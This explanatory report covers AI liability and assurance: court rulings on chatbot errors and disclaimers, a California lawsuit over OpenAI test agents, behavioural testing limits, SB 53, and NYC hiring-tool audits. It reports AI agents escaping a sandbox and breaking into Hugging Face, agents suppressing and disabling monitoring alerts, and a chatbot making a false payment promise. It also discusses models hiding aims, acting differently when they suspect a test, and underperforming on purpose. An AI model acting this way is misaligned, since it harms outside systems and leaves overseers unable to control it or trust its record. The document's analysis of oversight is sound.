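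Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. On June 1, a regional court in Berlin rejected a perfume company's trademark claim against Google over AI Overviews that pointed users to cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two rulings are compatible because the Berlin overviews largely matched the search results and linked a source for each statement.

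Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's own would encourage excessive filtering. That objection is strong against the Munich court's point about Google's "own words", which would cover nearly any AI summary. It is much weaker against the point about unsupported claims, because nobody else had made those claims, so the publishers had nobody else to sue.

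### The chatbot that promised to pay

In 2025 a user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for ¥9,999.

The court dismissed the claim, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). It held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the developer, because an AI system has no legal personality and the developer had not used it to convey an offer. It also held that the user could not reasonably rely on such a promise.

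In deciding liability for the wrong answer, the court classified generative AI as a service, so the user had to prove fault, which strict product liability would not have required. It interpreted the duty to take "effective measures" in China's 2023 rules as governing the developer's conduct, not as requiring the developer to guarantee accurate results. The developer had displayed clear warnings and shown that it used several layers of safeguards. The court would expect more from services in fields such as healthcare. Neither side appealed.

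This case differs from *Moffatt* mostly in what the user could reasonably believe. An airline might well offer refunds after travel, but hardly any company would pay ¥100,000 for a wrong address. The court's point about reliance would have been much weaker if the chatbot had offered a 10% discount on its developer's own subscription.

Its other point, that software cannot make a binding promise, would still have applied. By contrast, *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that the law of agency should hold businesses to their customer service chatbots' promises, because businesses choose to deploy the chatbots and can best prevent the harm.

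### A duty of care or a duty of result

| Case | What the claimant wanted | Did the claimant need to show fault? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Compensation | Yes | Customer won |
| Walters | Damages | Yes | OpenAI won |
| Hangzhou | Compensation | Yes | Developer won |
| Starbuck | Damages | Yes | Undecided |
| Hamm clinic | An order to stop | No | Consumer group won, not final |
| Munich publishers | An order to stop | No | Publishers mostly won, not final |

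Claimants who wanted money had to show fault. A German court can order a company to stop without finding fault, but it can fine the company for breaking that order only if the company was at fault, so the order is less strict than an absolute clause. Google must not repeat the banned claims about the publishers, and each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. If Google installed a good filter and one oddly worded answer got past it, the court would have to consider how careful Google had been.

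### Terms that take back the sales claim

A supplier can persuade a buyer by advertising accuracy, then state in the contract that it does not promise accurate output. Under an entire agreement clause, the signed contract replaces earlier promises. In a non-reliance clause, the buyer confirms that it did not rely on anything the sales team said.

In terms quoted by AEI, a US think tank, OpenAI warns that "Output may not always be accurate" and tells users to evaluate it. Walters pointed out that OpenAI had also marketed ChatGPT as a research tool. In a statement printed in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google likewise said both that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate and that people can "dig deeper and verify".

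A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is not dishonest in itself, since a product can be both useful and fallible. The warning may affect how a reader understands an answer, as it did in *Walters*, or help to show that the developer took care, as it did in Hangzhou. It is a weak defence when the chatbot has given a specific assurance, such as "you can apply within 90 days", because the customer cannot tell that this is one of the mistakes. It also does not bind someone like Starbuck when he is the subject of other users' conversations, because those users' terms are not a contract with him.

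Air Canada also argued that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether they would have done so. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, advises AI providers to keep dated versions of their warnings and terms, which Google will need in its Delaware case.

### When a disclaimer holds: the UK example

In contracts between businesses, UK law lets a supplier limit its liability if the limit is reasonable. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, this test applies when the buyer signs the supplier's standard terms. Courts consider factors such as the parties' bargaining power and whether the supplier could insure against the loss. No supplier can exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

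Two software cases show how the test works. In *St Albans v ICL*, a program overstated a council's population, so the council set a local tax too low. The courts refused to enforce a £100,000 cap on the supplier's liability, partly because it had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price paid, because two experienced companies had negotiated the deal on roughly equal terms. A large retailer that buys a chatbot with a clear accuracy disclaimer should therefore expect the disclaimer to hold.

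The buyer's second route is the Misrepresentation Act 1967, under which a supplier whose false statement of fact persuaded the buyer to sign must pay damages unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A vendor that called its tool "hallucination-free" would find that hard to prove. Non-reliance clauses must also pass the reasonableness test. In *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), a landlord told a tenant that it knew of no environmental problems, then learned of asbestos and did not correct the statement. The Court of Appeal held that a non-reliance clause did not protect the landlord.

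Consumers have stronger rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Suppose a gym's chatbot tells a customer that members can cancel at any time, and the customer joins because of this. The statement becomes a term of the contract, and the gym cannot exclude it in the small print. Under the Act, however, anything else the gym told the customer on the same occasion can qualify the statement. The gym could argue that the notice "AI can make mistakes" under the chat did this, but a warning that doesn't mention cancellation seems a weak qualification of a clear answer about it.

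If a consumer pays for an AI app that legally counts as digital content, the app must match its description, even if the developer was careful. If it counts as a service, the developer must use reasonable care and skill. Free chatbots mostly fall outside these rules.

A person defamed by a chatbot would rely on different law. Tedone notes that claimants in England and Wales must show serious harm to their reputation, which would be difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement.

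### What an absolute warranty would pay

Suppose a retailer pays £100,000 a year for a chatbot, and the supplier warrants that it will never give a wrong answer. The chatbot gives 200,000 answers, and 2,000 of them (1%) are wrong. Each wrong answer costs £15 in staff time to fix, and in 50 cases the retailer also pays a customer £400. The retailer loses £30,000 in staff time and £20,000 in payments to customers, a total of £50,000.

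English contract damages aim to put the buyer where it would have been if the supplier had kept its promise, so the retailer could claim the £50,000. It must prove the losses, they must have been foreseeable, and it must take reasonable steps to limit them. Errors that cost it nothing would earn only a token sum. A buyer can end the contract for a breach of warranty only if the contract says so or the breach is very serious.

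The retailer could also lose part of its claim if it relied on answers it knew to be unreliable. In *Lambert v Lewis* (1981), a farmer kept using a trailer coupling that he knew was broken, and could not pass the cost of the resulting accident to the seller. The retailer might argue that the warranty entitled it to trust the chatbot, but this argument gets weaker with every error the retailer notices.

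The supplier knows it will break the warranty. With 500 customers like this one, it would owe £25 million a year on £50 million of revenue. Insurance is unlikely to help, because insurers cover uncertain losses and this one is certain. The supplier could add £50,000 to each customer's fee, but the customers would then be paying for their own compensation and for the cost of disputes over it.

Rare, serious errors worry suppliers more. One wrong answer about a food allergy could cost a supplier far more than its fee, so a supplier that gives an absolute warranty will usually insist on capping its liability. If the cap is one year's fees, the customer can recover no more than a refund. A supplier that promises perfection knowing it is impossible also risks a fraud claim, and English law does not let it exclude liability for its own fraud.

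### Strict liability or a duty of care?

Supporters of strict liability argue that a company that profits from a system it knows will make mistakes should pay for those mistakes. Otherwise the cost falls on people who neither chose the system nor earned anything from it, such as Wolf River's owners, if their allegations are true. Strict liability also means victims don't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which Walters could not do.

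The best reply is that AI systems bring benefits that their suppliers do not collect. Suppose a chatbot's errors cost outsiders £500,000 a year, and £100,000 of extra checks would halve that. The supplier has good reason to pay for the checks under either rule, which leaves £250,000 of harm. If it earns £200,000 after paying for them, covering the remaining harm under strict liability leaves it with a £50,000 loss, so it withdraws the chatbot. That is the right result if nobody else benefits from the chatbot, but if users get £400,000 of value beyond what they pay, society as a whole is worse off without it.

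The case for a duty of care is that it rewards precautions worth taking without punishing a supplier for errors that nobody knows how to prevent. The Hangzhou court reasoned this way when it warned that strict liability would hinder innovation. The objection is that victims still bear the remaining £250,000, and that "reasonable care" may mean whatever the largest developers already do. Requiring suppliers to prove that they took care, as the UK does for false sales claims, would meet part of this objection but would not compensate anyone harmed by a careful supplier.

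EU law is moving toward strict liability for some harms. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove a defect but not negligence. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not damaged reputations or purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt or Walters.

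Strict liability seems right when a company's chatbot misinforms customers about the company's prices or policies, because the company knows the correct answer and can have the software display approved text. For general questions from users who have seen clear warnings, a duty of care makes more sense, since no developer can check every answer in advance.

People defamed by a chatbot need something in between. The Munich court suggested that a duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but it would not limit that duty to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with its sources. Grünecker thinks this may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. But a complaint does not undo earlier losses, such as the contracts Wolf River says its customers had already cancelled.

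## Promises of contained and monitored testing: California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about how well it contained and monitored its experimental models. In July, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident but objects to the lawsuit, and no court has ruled on the state's claims.

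The promises in this case concern how a developer behaves while it is still building a product. Outsiders can see much less of that than of what a finished product does, which was the subject of most of the promises in the earlier cases.

### The contested assurances

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges OpenAI's alleged assurances to the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI allegedly also said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to stop the models from breaking out and causing damage. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of not setting up the continuous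 monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities.

The state mostly paraphrases these assurances in its introduction. Their exact wording will matter, because "our sandboxes prevent escape" guarantees a result, while "we test in secure sandboxes" only describes a practice.

The state says that in the weeks before the July incident, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out. It also says the company learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If staff saw an alert and did nothing, the monitoring worked but the oversight failed, whereas if no alert appeared, the monitoring itself failed.

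OpenAI also told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That gap could help the state's case if OpenAI let people think the 27 were all of them. We can't calculate how often containment fails from the total without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. The total also leaves out any incidents that nobody noticed.

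### Two legal grounds

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI broke it by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and by misleading people about this.

The second ground is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. The state could still argue that OpenAI's testing endangered the public even if the company had promised nothing about its sandboxes. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, quotes Bonta's view that inadequately monitored models "pose a danger to anything connected to the internet". The nuisance claim may be harder to win, because the state has to show a threat to the public at large and OpenAI can point to the changes it has since made.

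The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return money it improperly obtained, and give up any profits from the practices. Civil penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. Together, the two would owe $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million people who had each read a misleading statement.

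### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

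That is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but a weaker one to the charge of deception, because a company has more reason to qualify its assurances if it knows that no one in its industry has solved the problem. The state also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to show that the company knew the danger. Using the warnings this way could discourage other developers from issuing them. But a general warning about AI does not tell anyone that a particular sandbox is weak.

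The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

In August, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments further, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, the company announced on September 25 a pause in training its most capable models, and the pause ended on October 1.

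### Three kinds of promise

A developer can promise that it follows a procedure, which an auditor can check from records, or that the procedure works at a stated rate, which an auditor can check by testing. It can also promise that a bad outcome will never happen, but no amount of testing can confirm that.

| Assurance | Kind of promise | What evidence could show |
|---|---|---|
| Constant oversight of test sessions (contested) | Procedure | Logs and staff rotas show any gaps |
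| Continuous monitoring under the Preparedness Framework (contested) | Procedure | Records show whether the system existed and ran |
| Robust monitoring (contested) | Performance, but with no stated rate | Staged escapes would show how many it misses |
| Sandboxes that prevent models from breaking out (contested) | Never | One escape refutes it, and no test confirms it |
| Tighter restrictions on internet access (August) | Procedure | Inspectors can check network settings and traffic |
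| Output stops within one minute of a halt order (illustrative) | Performance, with a stated limit | Timed drills |

Even the promises about procedure are open to dispute. The evaluation group METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to Johnson. A developer could call this "constant oversight" because software can watch every session without a break, but many readers would take the phrase to mean oversight by a person. Monitoring records are also reliable only if the agents can't interfere with them. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If an agent can do this, a log without alerts is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

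OpenAI could make "robust monitoring" measurable by staging escape attempts and counting how many the monitors catch. If they caught all of 300 independent attempts, the rule of three would imply with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of similar attempts. This estimate would not cover escape methods that nobody thought to stage, and a new model may find one.

A promise to stop a model's output within one minute of a halt order would be much better than the word "robust", because anyone with access could test it by timing a few hundred drills. But the minute would begin only when somebody gave the order. By its own account, OpenAI did not know for days in July that there was anything to stop, so the time it takes to notice an escape matters far more than the time to halt a job.

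If OpenAI promised that its sandboxes would prevent escape, the July incident disproved it. Tighter restrictions on internet access are easier to demonstrate, because an inspector can examine the connections without predicting what the model will do. They still don't guarantee containment, because an agent may misuse a connection that stays open and engineers sometimes misconfigure networks.

### What good behavior cannot prove

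None of the contested assurances is about a model's aims, but governments increasingly want evidence that advanced models have no hidden objectives, meaning aims that a model pursues without revealing them. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioral tests cannot provide this evidence. A model that hides an aim whenever it is tested will have the same test record as a model without that aim.

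Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model with one would misbehave in 1% of test scenarios. A model with a hidden aim would then have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 300 independent scenarios, so a clean result would cut the auditor's estimate from 5% to about 0.3%. But if a model with a hidden aim recognized every test and behaved well in it, it would always pass, just as a model without one would, and the auditor's estimate would stay at 5% no matter how many scenarios were run.

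Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if it "cannot be reproducibly checked by an independent party under comparable conditions", or if the evidence is of a kind that does not support inferring the developer's claim from what the testers observed. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a developer who says that a model has no hidden aims may be right, but a good test record cannot show it.

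They accept that behavioral tests are enough for many other claims, including limits on demographic bias, robustness against specified problems, and the presence of a capability, which a model demonstrates by using it. The absence of a dangerous capability is harder to show, because a model might perform badly on purpose.

For hidden aims and deception, Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes internally. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, a probe would flag about 1,000 honest answers along with 95–99 deceptive ones. The study's scenarios also may not resemble real deception, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu therefore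 propose combining probes with two other kinds of internal evidence, and think lawmakers should narrow the claims they demand if the combination doesn't work.

Another approach is to limit what a model can do, whatever its aims, for example by restricting its internet access. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this addresses a different question, since laws often concern the model itself. But to prevent a repeat of what happened in July, limiting the model's access seems more useful than judging its intentions.

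Seth and Sankarapu also rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks on whether outside verifiers have the access that each one's evidence requires. California's AI safety law, SB 53, got red, the worst rating, because verifiers do not widely have the access to a model's internals that they would need to check claims about catastrophic capability. Singapore's testing scheme did best, with a mixed green and amber rating.

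These ratings deserve some caution. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries, including SB 53, against the original text and used secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that the ratings depend partly on their judgment of what access verifiers should have. They based that judgment on agreements from 2024 and 2025, and some developers have since given outside evaluators deeper access. They also say California dropped civil penalties when SB 53 replaced an earlier, vetoed bill, but SB 53 includes them. None of this affects their main argument, which doesn't depend on the ratings.

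### When a model suspects a test

Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models distinguished tests from ordinary use. The argument would matter less if models could not do this. Suppose that in 95% of a tester's cases, a model raises the possibility that it is being tested.

This would leave testers with little evidence about how the model acts when it suspects nothing, though it would not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion or had anything to hide. If testers ran 1,000 cases, the model would not mention a possible test in about 50 of them. If it behaved well in all 50, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of misbehavior in such cases would be about 6%, compared with 0.3% if it behaved well in all 1,000. Even in those 50, it might have suspected a test without mentioning it.

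Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by copying real tasks from company systems. They can also compare a model's behavior when it mentions a test with its behavior when it doesn't. Finding no difference is mildly reassuring. A supplier could honestly report such a comparison, but it should not promise, based on the result, that the model behaves the same when nobody is watching.

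### SB 53 and promises that developers write themselves

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

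These bans do not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that writes "we tested for hidden aims in these ways and found none" should therefore not violate them, even if a hidden aim turns up later. It would be harder to defend "our model has no hidden aims" as reasonable, since no available test could have supported it.

The law is less strict about what the framework must promise, because developers write their own. In a February dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behavior at that risk level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

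OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on indirect tests and its experts' judgment, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating.

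OpenAI may have intended its reading from the start, but it wrote the ambiguous sentence and benefited from the ambiguity. A lawyer advising another developer might well conclude that "we apply appropriate monitoring" is safer to publish than "we monitor every test run and investigate every alert within an hour". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

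A developer can be only so vague. SB 53 lists topics that the framework must address, including the risks of using models internally, and a vague statement can still be misleading. A developer can also change a specific commitment that proves unworkable, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Even so, the law probably encourages vagueness about results, because a developer that states no detection rate cannot fall short of one. Regulators could reduce this incentive by holding developers to any reasonable reading of an unclear commitment, much as Ferguson proposed for the word "bias".

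Vague promises have not protected OpenAI from lawsuits. Before California's suit, at least eight states had sued the company over alleged harm from ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that the product was safe. The Arizona Attorney General makes a similar accusation in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The states' claims are still allegations. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the product.

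## What an auditor can sign: New York City's hiring-tool audits

An auditor can confirm that a hiring tool's published selection rates follow the formula New York City prescribes, but can't properly confirm that the tool is "unbiased", because the word alone doesn't specify what to measure. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that rely heavily on such tools to have them audited every year and to publish the results, but it sets no passing score. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18 and could not tell how many of the others had broken the law.

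### Suitable criteria

An attestation is an independent practitioner's signed conclusion on whether a claim meets stated criteria. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for attestations about anything other than past financial accounts, defines criteria as the "benchmarks used to measure or evaluate" the subject. Accounting standards provide the benchmarks for a company's accounts, but somebody has to write them for a hiring tool.

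ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The US attestation standard, AT-C 105, has a similar list: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. The table applies both lists to two claims about a hiring tool.

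| Test | "The system is unbiased" | "The selection rates follow the city's formula" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: helps readers decide | Yes, applicants want to know this | Yes, but less directly |
| Complete: omits nothing that could change the conclusion | No, it names no groups or measures | Yes, for this narrow claim |
| Reliable: similar auditors reach similar results | No, they may choose different measures | Mostly |
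| Neutral or objective: does not favor one result | No, the supplier can pick a flattering measure | Yes, the city chose the formula |
| Understandable: readers take it the same way | No | Yes, with a short explanation |
| Measurable | Not until someone defines it | Yes |

ICAEW suggests testing criteria taken from a law by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared. "Unbiased" fails this test because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. One auditor could approve a tool for its equal error rates while another rejected it for its unequal selection rates. The client can solve this by defining the word, as long as readers of the auditor's report can see the definition.

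### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the selection rates are correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything suggested a material error.

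Suppose an employer's software left 300 rejected applicants out of the data. An auditor giving reasonable assurance might trace a sample of applications into the data set and find some missing. An auditor giving limited assurance might only ask staff how they extracted the data and check that the totals looked plausible, and could easily miss the problem. Neither level is a guarantee, and choosing limited assurance doesn't make a vague claim auditable, since ICAEW says that criteria unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other.

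New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* does not require either level. It calls for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", and the city does not approve or list auditors. Auditors must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The vendor may still arrange the audit. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also do not specify what evidence the auditor should collect, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

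### How Local Law 144 works

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen applicants for a specific job or staff seeking promotion. The job must generally be linked to a New York City office. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which the city interprets narrowly. Software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the software's score at 40%, an interview at 40% and references at 20% therefore appears not to need an audit.

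The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, the share of its applicants that the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women, the rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and the women's impact ratio is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants as the selection rate.

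The employer must publish the date of the audit, the date it started using the tool, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. It must also publish how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Applicants who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice before the employer uses the tool on them. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

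Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has done what the law requires, though it may still be violating discrimination law. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the ratio alone does not settle whether an employer discriminated.

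### What the ratio misses

The impact ratio compares how often applicants from different groups are selected, but it doesn't measure whether those selected were suitable. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would therefore score close to 1. The law requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can leave out age and disability.

For tools that give scores, an impact ratio based on the median may not reflect disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

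Chance also affects these ratios, and the employer does not have to publish a margin of error. If we treat the 300 applicants in the first example as a random sample of the people the tool will screen, the 95% confidence interval for the women's ratio runs from about 0.43 to 1.04, so the data are compatible with both severe disparity and none. In the city's illustration, the ratio of 0.33 for Asian women is based on only 12 applicants, three of whom scored above the median. If one more had done so, the ratio would have been 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some meaningless numbers but also means that the results often omit Native American applicants.

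The audited data may come mostly from other employers. An employer that already uses a tool can rely on an audit of data pooled from many employers if it contributes its own data. Suppose the other employers have 9,700 applicants and a women's ratio of 0.95, and one employer adds 300 applicants with a ratio of 0.6. The pooled ratio is still about 0.94, and that employer can publish the pooled figure.

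Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of the 116 they found, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Auditors are not allowed to guess the missing details, so the researchers calculated how far each ratio could move if all the applicants with missing details belonged to one group. Suppose the example with 300 applicants had 50 more whose sex was unknown. If all 50 were women, rejecting them all would lower the women's ratio to 0.44, and selecting them all would raise it to 1.56.

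Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others. This assumption is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do.

Some audits had more basic faults. An auditor may use test data when an employer has too little real data, but the city sets no standards for test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores don't measure how the tool treats people. More than half the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the city's definition. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so even this fairly precise formula was not fully reliable.

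### How many employers complied?

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students search for employers' audits as a job seeker might. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything missed.

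The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. These low figures are not a compliance rate, because an employer without an audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the law's narrow definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

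The sample leaned toward professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Still, a job seeker would have the same difficulty finding an audit. One employer published an audit but argued in a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Nine of the 386 ratios in these reports (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are closer than they look, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, and a full audit has about 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and spread at random, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

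Published audits may also show better results than unpublished ones. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, since publishing it could help someone suing for discrimination. The fines for not publishing are at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

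### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

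The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. Both reviews probably understate noncompliance, because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, which left out employers that should have published one and didn't.

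The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them can't complain about it.

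Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

Other states have avoided mandatory audits. Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But a rejected applicant there may have no published figures to start a case with. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to notify applicants but not to commission audits. It lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test, though a bad result could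 still be used against them.

### Certificates and control reports

Suppliers often answer questions about an AI product with a certificate that covers how the company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organization uses to manage its AI. An outside body can certify that a company has such a system and uses it, but the certificate does not cover the accuracy or fairness of any particular output. A certified company could assess the risk of biased hiring, record it, assign someone to reduce it, and still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.67.

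ICAEW similarly says that ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for managing information security, is not suitable on its own as criteria for an assurance report. A company first has to turn it into specific control objectives. The same probably applies to ISO/IEC 42001.

A SOC 2 report comes closer to testing what a supplier does. An accountant examines a service company's controls, such as those over security or confidentiality. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Suppose a supplier's stated control is that a manager approves every model update before release, and it released 60 updates in a year. The auditor checks 25 at random and finds an approval for each. If six of the 60 had lacked approval, the auditor would have had a 3% chance of missing all six. The sample is therefore good evidence that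 managers usually approved updates, but it doesn't show whether they were right to approve them.

AI-specific schemes test the model itself. Singapore's AI Verify, which Seth and Sankarapu rated highest, combines technical tests with a questionnaire. As with any test of a sample, the results hold only for similar cases and for the version tested.

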